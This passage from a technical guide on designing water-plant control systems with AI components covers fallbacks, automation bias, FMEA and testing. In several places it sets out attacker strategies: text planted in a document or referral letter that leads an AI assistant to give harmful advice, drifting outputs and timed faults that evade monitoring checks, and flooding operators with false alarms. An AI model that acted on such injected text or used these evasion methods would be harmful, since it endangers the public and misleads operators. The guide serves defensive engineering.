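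### Attackers who trigger the fallback

An attacker who can't get a harmful command past the checks may still be able to trigger the fallback, as the attackers who changed PLC passwords in July 2026 did. The engineer can examine this with worst-output substitution by treating the trigger as another output and assuming the adversary starts the fallback at the worst moment and keeps the plant in it for as long as possible. If the fallback is to stop the pump and the tank is at 0.3 mg/L, the chlorine falls below the lower limit in 97 minutes, so the fallback itself causes the harm. If the fallback is the fixed dose, the chlorine rises towards 1.0 mg/L and the attacker causes little more than a nuisance.

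An attacker might also want the plant in its fallback because the fallback is easier to attack. Disabling B leaves the PLC dependent on the analyser, which would benefit someone who has already tampered with the analyser. Staff may also open a remote connection for a supplier's engineer during the emergency. The limits on the target and the separate device should therefore stay in force in every mode, and emergency access needs the same checks as normal access.

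Requiring a person to approve the return to the AI prevents rapid switching, but it also lets an attacker keep the AI out of use by repeatedly triggering the fallback. This is acceptable if the plant can run cheaply on its fallback for weeks. If it can't, managers will feel pressure to switch the checks off, and the attacker may gain more from that than from the original attack.

### Operating by hand

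The last fallback in a plan is often manual operation, but many organisations don't know whether they could sustain it. In the SANS survey of 696 people, 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security reports that another 34% said they were partly capable and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% presumably said no.

Infosecurity Magazine gives the same 15% and 40%, and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) repeats the 40%. Claroty sells OT security and sponsored the survey. All three sources use the same survey responses, so their agreement confirms that the figure was reported accurately, but not that the respondents judged their plants correctly.

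The question was about running without central control systems such as SCADA, which is a far greater loss than that of an AI component. A plant that couldn't last two days by hand might run for months without A, as long as its PLC and displays still worked. The 15% therefore shows how weak manual operation is as a last resort, and is a good reason to put conventional control ahead of it in the plan.

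Security leaders were much more confident. When asked about a complete compromise of their IT, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. None expected production to suffer. The two groups answered different questions and the sample of leaders was smaller, so the gap may be narrower than it looks. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing. They required IT security staff in 83% of their discussion exercises, but required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the plant by hand, in only 58%.

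It is hard to tell whether manual skills are declining. In the SANS Institute's 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. Comparing this with the 15% would be misleading, because a practised plan might cover only a few hours.

CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need when it fails. Operators get less practice as the AI works better. The agencies recommend teaching staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Knowledge also tends to be concentrated in a few people. In the SANS survey, 68% said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

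At the water plant, an operator would test a sample and adjust the pump's dial by hand. Hourly tests are frequent enough, because even a full dose takes 97 minutes to reach the upper limit. But keeping one person on site at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees can cover. Locking the dial at a fixed dose needs far less attention, and operators could use hand testing mainly to confirm that the fixed dose is working.

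### CI Fortify

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare operators of critical infrastructure for a conflict in which outside services fail. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the initiative's planning assumption that connections to telecoms, the internet and vendors "will be unreliable" and that attackers "will have some access" to the OT network. CISA also asks operators to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases.

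CI Fortify has two parts, isolation and recovery, which the American Hospital Association summarises (AHA, 2026). Isolation means disconnecting from business networks and third parties before an attack can spread to operational technology (OT). Recovery means documenting systems, backing up critical files, and practising how to replace systems or switch to manual operation if isolation fails. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) passed the advice on to water utilities two days after the launch. CI Fortify is not binding, but Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises infrastructure companies, expects it to be difficult to ignore after an incident (*CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*).

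The Australian Signals Directorate had given similar advice earlier in *CI Fortify* (2025), which tells operators to work out which OT systems each critical service needs, then choose where to cut those systems off from everything else. In July 2026, the Directorate added that isolation triggers manual processes and interrupts links to other organisations, such as neighbouring utilities, so operators should plan isolation with those organisations (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

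Neither country's initiative is specifically about AI, but both are relevant to where a plant runs its AI components. If the waterworks isolates itself, it loses A at once, while B keeps running on its server inside the plant. This may be a reason to move A into the plant as well, but CISA's planning assumption also includes an intruder inside the OT network, whom isolation would not remove. B's server and the PLC could then both be compromised while the plant is cut off from outside help. The dial on the pump would still work because it has no network connection.

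## When the output goes to a person

A person who reads an AI component's advice can refuse to follow it. It is tempting to mark this approval as an independent check on the graph of influence paths, but it counts as one only under four conditions:

- The person has evidence that doesn't come from the component.
- The person has time to examine that evidence before acting.
- The person has the skill to judge it.
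- The person has the authority to refuse the advice, and won't get into trouble for doing so.

If one of these is missing, the approval adds no check on the output. An operator who presses "accept" because the screen shows nothing else to base a decision on is, in effect, only relaying the component's output.

### Resetting the chlorine trip

Suppose the water plant's separate device reads 3.0 mg/L and switches the pump from the PLC to the dial. C then sends the operator a message that the trip was false because the device's analyser is faulty, along with a draft reset. The reset would return the pump to the PLC and switch the device off until someone services the analyser. C may have made an ordinary mistake, or an attacker may have planted text in a document that C read.

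If the trip was real and the PLC is still commanding the full dose, this advice is dangerous. The tank was at about 3.42 mg/L when control passed to the dial. An immediate reset with the device off would raise the concentration at the outlet above 4.0 mg/L in 22 minutes.

The operator's display shows B's estimate, and C may have used the same number, so agreement between the display and C would prove little. Bad control logic could also have removed the PLC's check of B against the plant's analyser. The device's own reading and a hand test of the water don't depend on B, C or the PLC.

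The operator has plenty of time to decide, because the dial keeps the water fit to send out, but less time to collect evidence. With the pump on its dial, the chlorine falls from 3.42 to about 1.9 mg/L in four hours and 1.2 in ten. An operator who puts off the hand test until the end of a ten-hour night would get a result close to the 1.0 that a false trip leaves behind, and would wrongly conclude that C was right.

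Operators routinely test chlorine but may not routinely read control logic, so an engineer has to approve any part of the draft that changes the PLC's program. The operator also needs permission to leave the pump on the dial all night, even though the plant loses the savings from A. Approval is therefore an independent check on C only if the plant requires a prompt hand test before every reset.

### People who received wrong advice

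Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, measured it in 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. With every image came a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

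| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the mammogram and were trained to read it, yet even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases with a misleading suggestion. Independent evidence on the screen is evidently not enough to prevent such errors when the suggestion is there too.

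The experimenters chose the error rate of 12 in 40, so the results don't show how often a real product would mislead anyone. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, adds that the study did not compare these results with those of readers working without AI. The study therefore measures the difference between the effects of good and bad advice, not the overall effect of having advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that a missing flag affects where people look, before they have formed a judgement.

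Doctors using language models show a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

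Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases had wrong advice, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university notice for a talk on this research, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted doctors. The trial doesn't support this more worrying claim, because its comparison group also had AI advice.

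Errors of this kind also reach patients. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

The 2025 trial gives some idea of what would follow a successful prompt injection against a medical assistant. If an attacker hid an instruction in a referral letter and the assistant returned a confident wrong diagnosis, the doctor would be in the same position as the trial's doctors who received planted errors. But an attacker could choose the error that a doctor is least likely to notice. Chepuri and Srivastava's tests on robot planners don't show how often such an injection would succeed.

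### When advice helps

Advice also improves many decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. According to the review, correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong support pushed accuracy well below what people achieved alone. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%.

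Results for language models vary widely. In a 2024 trial with 50 US doctors, those with access to a model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors who had the model therefore probably rejected or overlooked a lot of good advice.

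Training may help people to use such advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. This is probably the trial for which KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points. KAUST credits the training, but everyone in the trial had it, so the gain more likely comes from giving trained doctors access to the model. The doctors in the 2025 trial with planted errors were also trained, but that didn't protect them from the errors.

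Written cases may exaggerate both the benefit and the harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed texts or structured tasks, not from consultations in which the doctor is still asking questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, which found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. The paper considers this compelling evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The finding is reassuring, but it would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

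Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If correct advice adds *g* points to a person's accuracy and wrong advice takes away *l*, the advice is worth having as long as the share of wrong advice stays below

*g* / (*g* + *l*).

If correct advice gains people 10 points and wrong advice loses them 30, they are better off with the advice as long as less than a quarter of it is wrong. A good product can keep ordinary faults below that rate. But a low error rate doesn't protect against an attacker, who can leave the advice correct for months and then make it wrong in the one case that matters.

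### The FDA's test for independent review

US medical law has its own version of the four conditions. It exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The guidance is final but not binding.

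To meet Criterion 4, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- list the inputs it needs and the quality they must have;
- explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm;
- show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted data.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information can escape enforcement, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours. Software that gives advice on chronic back pain can also qualify, but not if the pain is acute and follows an injury.

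*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Engineers have an advantage because they can compare the time a review takes with the process safety time.

The FDA cites a single conference paper from 2004 for its statement that urgency increases automation bias. The newer trials provide much better evidence that the bias exists, but they don't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

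A more serious weakness is that Criterion 4 is about what the developer intends and discloses. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians review the basis, although the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. The radiologists in the mammography study could review the basis, since it was the image on their screen.

Much of the recommended information also comes from the software or its maker. A description of how the developers tested a model last year won't reveal that someone altered it last night, and compromised software can display false facts about the patient. The clinician would have to compare the advice with test results from another system. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, software that meets all the criteria is exempt from device regulation. The regulator examines this software less closely because it expects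 the clinician to do more of the checking.

### Harm without a false statement

A person who checks every sentence of C's output may still come to the wrong decision, because C can mislead without writing anything untrue.

FDA divides the errors that automation bias causes into commission (following wrong advice) and omission (failing to act because no prompt came). Omission is the plainest case in which approval fails, because when C's summary leaves out an alarm, the operator has nothing to refuse.

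Ranking can have the same effect. Suppose C lists twelve genuine alarms and puts the chlorine alarm last. If each takes ten minutes to deal with, the operator gets to it after 110 minutes, but a full dose takes the outlet past its upper limit in 97 minutes. The separate device would have acted by then, but a plant without one would already be sending out water above the limit.

A delay does harm even if the summary is complete and in the right order. Suppose the plant has an alarm at 2.5 mg/L. A full dose reaches that level after 44 minutes, which leaves 54 minutes before the outlet passes 4.0 mg/L. If C collects alarms into an hourly summary, the operator may read about this one too late.

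### How many alarms are real

Too many alarms can be as harmful as too few. Suppose an AI detector checks a plant once an hour, and the plant has a fault in one hour out of 1,000. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours.

In 100,000 hours there are 100 faulty hours, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal hours. The share of alarms that are real is

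99 / (99 + 999) = 9%.

A detector that seems 99% accurate is wrong in ten out of eleven alarms because normal hours far outnumber faulty ones. The operator gets about 96 alarms a year, nearly two a week, and about nine are real.

| Detector | Faults caught | False alarms in normal hours | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| Catches every fault | 100% | 1% | 9% |
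| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 98% | 0.01% | 91% |

Improving detection barely changes this share, but adding a second detector changes it a lot. Most of that benefit disappears if both detectors read B's estimate, as it does when analysers share a sampling pipe.

C's claim of a false trip is hard to evaluate from its record. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that called every one of these alarms false would be right 91% of the time and would never identify a real fault. After months of correct answers, the operator would have good reason to trust it, as the radiologists did after ten correct suggestions. The plant should therefore judge C by how many of the real faults it recognises, not by how often it is right.

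An attacker can make the problem worse without hiding anything, by triggering false alarms. Ten more a day would mean that only about 1 alarm in 430 was real. Operators would have little time for other work if they investigated every alarm, and would miss the real one if they stopped investigating.

### When the other evidence is false too

The advice to compare C's summary with the full alarm list assumes that the list is right. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes attacks in which such a list may be wrong. The agencies published the advisory in April and expanded it in July.

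The attackers found controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the project files, which contain the controller's program, and then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also altered the data on operators' displays. According to the FBI and its partners, the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators.

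At one site, the attackers' version of the program kept the logic that later stages of the process needed, but added logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. Much of the equipment may therefore have seemed to work as usual.

In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and cost money. The advisory documents no catastrophic physical failure, as Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out, and it doesn't describe any AI component. But it shows that attackers have already interfered with the evidence an operator would use to check an AI component.

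In the water plant, the same attack would remove the chlorine alarm from the PLC and fix the display at a normal 1.0 mg/L. C would correctly report that there are no active alarms, and an operator who opened the full alarm list would find it empty. The list depends on the PLC but not on C, so it can show alarms that C omitted but not alarms that the PLC never raised.

The separate device and the hand test would still give the true level. The operator should read the analyser on the device itself, because an intruder in the PLC could also change any reading sent through it to the control room.

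### Remedies

Plants and hospitals can make approval more reliable in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Remedy | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings from a separate source | Evidence the component can't alter | The person sees the advice first and barely looks at the readings |
| Recording a judgement before the advice appears | An opinion the advice hasn't influenced | The person has too little evidence to form one, or fills in the form carelessly |
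| A second person | Another chance to notice an error | Both people rely on the same advice or display |
| A delay before irreversible actions | Time to collect evidence | Waiting is itself dangerous, or the evidence disappears |

Evidence on recording a judgement first is limited. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they could use an AI chatbot, and their accuracy rose. Every student ranked the diagnoses first, so the study doesn't show whether doing so made a difference. But a plant that records operators' judgements before they see C's output could find out how often C changes their minds and whether the changes are for the better.

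Adding a second person helps less if both people see the AI's advice. The very experienced radiologists were wrong in 54.5% of the misleading cases. If two of them erred independently, both would be wrong in about 30% of those cases, but the same suggestion would mislead both, so the true figure is probably much higher. The second person should therefore work without seeing the advice.

A delay should apply only to actions that remove a protection, such as switching off the separate device, and never to stopping an overdose. In some fields, planners can make time for review by starting early. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes air traffic planning that starts up to seven days before the flights, which gives people ample time to review automated recommendations.

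Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a company that runs an electricity transmission network. GridOptions presents the operator with several possible actions and the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one to accept or reject. This should give the operator more reason to think, and they say it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. However, their paper is conceptual and offers no trial with operators to support the claim. We can't assume that grid operators make errors at the same rates as radiologists and doctors, because their training, displays and deadlines are different. Someone who compromised the tool could also falsify the evidence on both sides.

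Explanations have produced mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology advice with step-by-step reasoning improved doctors' accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and also did better than advice without an explanation. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation can expose an accidental error in the reasoning, but an attacker who controls the model can make it produce a convincing argument for the wrong answer.

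A randomised trial offers more direct evidence on one remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light. The score and light were based on the average rating from three language models from different families.

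The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models could probably recognise them fairly easily. If all the models made the same mistake, the light might well be green even though the answer was wrong.

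For the chlorine trip, the water plant can combine several remedies without much cost:

1. As soon as the device trips, the operator tests a water sample by hand and writes down the result and whether the trip looks real.
2. Only then does the operator open C's summary.
3. A second person, who hasn't seen the summary, tests a fresh sample with a different kit.
4. If both results are close to 1.0 mg/L, the operator returns the pump to the PLC and leaves the device switched on.
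5. If either result is high, the pump stays on its dial until staff have found the cause.

If the device's analyser needs servicing, the pump also stays on its dial setting until the work is finished. At night the second person may have to drive in from home, but an hour's wait loses little evidence, because after a real overdose the tank would still be at about 2.9 mg/L an hour later.

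## Recording failure modes and testing the design

The steps for resetting the chlorine trip help only if someone wrote them down beforehand, and the plant needs similar preparation for every other way its AI components can fail. A failure mode is a distinct way a component's output can be wrong, late, missing or misleading. It describes what the receiver gets rather than the cause, because the PLC gets no output from A whether A has crashed or an intruder has silenced it.

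### Eight failure modes

| Failure mode | What happens | Sign that reveals it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No output arrives | A timer runs out | Switch to the fallback |
| Late | The output arrives after its deadline | Its timestamp is too old | Discard it and treat it as missing |
| Stale | The output arrives on time but describes an earlier state | It stays the same while the process changes | Switch to another source |
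| Out of range | The value lies outside the permitted limits | A range check | Reject it and raise an alarm |
| Plausible but wrong | The value passes the range and rate checks but is false | An independent measurement disagrees | Use the other measurement and investigate |
| Slowly drifting | The error grows in steps too small to notice | The average disagreement moves one way for days | Switch to the fallback, then recalibrate or retrain |
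| Oscillating | The output swings back and forth | A count of reversals per hour | Hold a steady, safe value |
| Wrong at many sites at once | The same error appears wherever the same model or service runs | Several sites report the same trouble | Each site uses its own local fallback |

Stale outputs are easy to miss because the messages keep arriving. If B's server partly crashes, it may keep sending 0.9 mg/L with a new timestamp each time, so the timestamp should give the time of the sensor readings, not the time of sending. If B freezes at 0.9 mg/L while the target is 1.0 mg/L and the PLC goes to full dose, B and the analyser differ by more than 0.3 mg/L after about 8 minutes.

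If B's error grows by 0.01 mg/L a day, a single comparison with the analyser exceeds that 0.3 mg/L tolerance only after 30 days. Staff who average 100 independent comparisons a day could notice the drift after about three days, because random noise that scatters individual comparisons by about 0.1 mg/L scatters their average by only 0.01. CISA and its partners suggest a similar technique, statistical process control, for spotting odd predictions from a maintenance model like D.

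The tank smooths out fast oscillations in the dose. If the dose swings 1.0 mg/L above and below its average once an hour, the chlorine at the outlet swings only 0.04 mg/L above and below its own average. If the same swing takes a day, the outlet figure is 0.69 mg/L. An engineer who watches only the outlet would miss the hourly swing until the pump wore out, so reversals should be counted from the pump commands.

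Staff at a single plant cannot tell that an error is affecting many sites. Operators at the waterworks would see A's targets fall and might attribute it to the weather. Neighbouring plants that share a supplier need a way to share observations without going through that supplier.

A plausible but wrong output is the most dangerous of the eight because nothing in the message shows that it is wrong. If B reported "unknown" outside its normal conditions, as Zheng and colleagues propose for perception software, some of these errors would become obvious. But an intruder on B's server can make B report a normal status.

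### Writing the record

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to record failures. An engineer lists the failure modes of each part and works out how each one would affect the system. The table has three entries for the water plant, with the times from earlier calculations.

| | A sends a target of 10 mg/L | B reports one-fifth of the true value | Faulty control logic runs the pump at full dose |
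|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Out of range | Plausible but wrong | Plausible but wrong (C's draft) |
| Cause | Stolen account at the supplier, or a model error | Intruder on B's server, or poisoned training data | C drafted it, and an engineer loaded it without a proper test |
| Effect if nothing intervenes | Outlet passes 4.0 mg/L in 97 minutes | Outlet passes 4.0 mg/L in 97 minutes to 5.5 hours | Outlet passes 4.0 mg/L in 97 minutes |
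| Detection | Gateway's range check | Comparison with the plant's analyser | Separate device, at 3.0 mg/L |
| Time to detect | Less than a second | One comparison, if the error starts suddenly | 60 minutes |
| Response | Gateway rejects the target; PLC keeps the last valid one | PLC uses the analyser | Device switches the pump to its dial |
| Time to respond | None; the pump never receives the command | One control cycle | 15 minutes |
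| Remaining risk | A can still choose any target from 0.6 to 2.0 mg/L | B can still be wrong by up to 0.3 mg/L | The switch may fail, which leaves the second stage at 3.5 mg/L |
| Owner | Control engineer | Instrument technician | Safety engineer |

The times to detect and respond must fit within the process safety time. For the faulty logic, they total 75 of the 97 minutes, which leaves 22 minutes. The entry for B is less certain than it looks, because an intruder can delay detection by lowering the estimate gradually, so that the difference takes longer to exceed 0.3 mg/L.

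The owner should work for the plant and have the authority to change the design. A's supplier can't own the first entry, since its own account system may be the cause.

Many versions of FMEA also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A failure that could poison the town but seems very unlikely might get 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while a frequent nuisance gets 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. An attacker can cause the unlikely failure on purpose, so the plant records severity separately and lists times instead of likelihoods.

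The training of a model needs its own analysis. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes a process FMEA, which examines the steps of training for sources of bias and limitation. For B, one step is copying chlorine readings from the historian. If that step drops the readings from every night shift, B learns nothing about low flow, and no check of the finished model file would reveal why.

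### Failures that happen together

In an FMEA, analysts usually consider one failure at a time and assume that everything else works. The record for B relies on the analyser to reveal a false estimate, and the record for the analyser would likewise rely on B. Each record is sound alone, but if one stolen password gives access to both, an intruder can make both report one-fifth of the true value. The two readings would then agree, and the PLC would drive the concentration in the tank towards 5.0 mg/L.

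Checking every combination isn't practical. Four components with eight failure modes each give 32 entries, 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three, though some of these can't occur together. Scenario analysis reduces the work by starting from causes:

1. Choose an event that could affect several parts, such as a stolen password, a bad update, a power cut or a blocked sampling pipe.
2. Mark every entry in which that event disables the component, the detection or the response.
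3. Work out the combined effect and the time left, assuming an attacker picks the order and the moment.
4. Add a check that the event can't disable, or have a senior manager accept the risk in writing.

For the stolen password, step 2 removes B and the analyser but leaves the separate device, which has no network connection. The town stays safe, but with one protection instead of three. Repeating the exercise with a blocked sampling pipe would show whether the device's analyser and the plant's analyser share a pipe. If they do, the plant needs a second one.

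The order of events matters because an attacker can prepare. Someone who triggers false alarms for a week and then waits for the night when the device is out of service needs only one harmful command. FMEA would list these events separately, as a nuisance, a routine maintenance job and a command that the device normally catches. The unsafe commands from STPA are a good source of such scenarios because the analyst has already paired each command with the context that makes it dangerous.

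Scenario analysis has no natural end. If the analysis omits a cause, it also omits every combination that the cause produces, and the method does not reveal the omission. Inviting people who know different parts of the plant, including the electrician and the night operators, helps uncover missing causes.

### Five tests, from a desk to the site

The times in the record are predictions until someone tests them. CISA and its partners advise testing on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the working plant. Early tests can be crude so that they are quick to repeat.

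| Test | What the plant does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the checks and fallbacks against a simulated tank | The outlet stays between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/L in every case | Any case crosses a limit, or the simulation doesn't match the real tank |
| Hardware in the loop | Connects the real models of PLC, gateway and separate device to the simulated tank | Every response meets its recorded time | A response is late, even if the water stays within limits |
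| Injected wrong outputs | Replaces an AI component's output with each failure mode | The check named in the record reacts | A different layer has to step in |
| Attack exercise | Gives a test team control of an AI component on the test equipment | The team can't push the simulated outlet past a limit | It can, or staff can't work out from the logs what it did |
| Disconnection drill | Runs the real plant without its AI components and outside links | The shift on duty keeps the water within limits by following written instructions | The shift needs a password, person or service that the drill has cut off |

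A simulation is useful only to the extent that it matches the real tank, which the plant can check with a harmless experiment. If operators raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/L, the balance equation predicts 1.32 mg/L at the outlet after four hours. A reading of 1.2 mg/L would mean that chlorine decay matters and the simulation has to include it. TR 5469 recommends documenting what a simulation leaves out, because a fault that depends on the missing part will never show up in simulated tests.

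The technical report also explains why a plant needs both simulated and physical tests. Engineers can simulate combinations of faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to try for real. Physical tests expose effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a middle option between the two. CISA and its partners note that simulated controllers speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. At the water plant they do matter, because the delays in the real PLC and device are part of what the engineer wants to measure.

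Fault injection tests each entry in the record. At one plant, the engineer can inject seven of the eight failure modes. The other, an error at many sites, can't be tested at a single site. Injecting the seven for both A and B from starting levels of 0.3, 1.0 and 2.9 mg/L gives 42 cases. The pass condition is strict because the water can stay safe even when one protection fails. For example, the engineer might send a target of 10 mg/L, which the gateway accepts, and the separate device might trip an hour later. The water stays safe, but the gateway doesn't work, and the plant has been relying on one protection without its staff knowing.

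A few injections can also be run on the working plant if they are harmless even when the check fails. A target of 2.1 mg/L should trigger the gateway's limit of 2.0, and if it doesn't, the town gets water at 2.1. Adding 0.4 mg/L to B's estimate should make the PLC switch to the analyser, and if it doesn't, the outlet settles at 0.6 mg/L.

For the attack exercise, the test team should start with control of the component, for example by being given B's administrator password, so that the exercise tests whether the rest of the design holds. Two weeks of failed attempts to break into B's server would show little about whether the chlorine is safe, since a better team might succeed in three. The team should run the exercise on the test equipment, which should hold invented data where possible, because a real attacker could exploit a copy of the plant's control program left on a poorly protected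 test machine.

The disconnection drill should last 24 hours, because a shorter one could miss a wrong dose and a full day includes the night shift and at least one handover. The engineer who designed the fallback should not be in the room when the drill starts, because that engineer may not be on duty when the plant needs the fallback.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a safety function passes all *n* tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably possible:

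*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a function passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a function with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most about one time in 20.

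Most plants will find even 300 physical tests hard to carry out. A full-dose test of the separate device takes 75 minutes, so 300 of them take 375 hours, or nearly 16 days without a break. A single failure raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the engineer would need 473 tests in total, with only that one failure, to get back to 1%. If the engineer repairs the fault, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier tests were of a different device.

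The number also depends on what counts as a separate test. Running the same simulation 300 times from the same starting level gives the same answer each time, so it counts as only one test. If the engineer divides 300 tests equally among eight failure modes, each mode gets about 37, so the failure rate for any one mode could still be as high as 8%.

TR 5469 states that such figures assume the test conditions are similar enough to those in operation. It also suggests including more of the rare but serious events than would occur naturally. This is a good way to find faults, but the test's overall failure rate then no longer describes ordinary operation, so the engineer should report the rare cases separately.

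This arithmetic doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the conditions for a fault. Suppose the separate device's analyser cleans itself for one hour in every 1,000 and can't measure chlorine during that hour. If the engineer runs 300 tests at random times, there is a 74% chance that none of them falls in a cleaning hour, and the claim of a failure rate below 1% is true for random faults. But an attacker who has changed the control logic can hold the outlet at 2.9 mg/L, wait for the cleaning to start, and then run the pump at full dose. The outlet passes 4.0 mg/L after 40 minutes, with 20 minutes of cleaning still to go. This raises the device's failure rate from one in 1,000 for random faults to close to 100% for this attack.

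To fix this, the engineer would do better to identify when each protection is unavailable and arrange a backup for those times than to run more random tests. In this case, the device could switch the pump to its dial setting whenever the analyser is cleaning itself.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system fails safely. Even 10,000 perfect estimates from B would not show whether the PLC switches to the analyser when B's server crashes.

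### Logs

After an incident, staff need to know whether the AI component was wrong and why. CISA and its partners recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, under each component's own identity.

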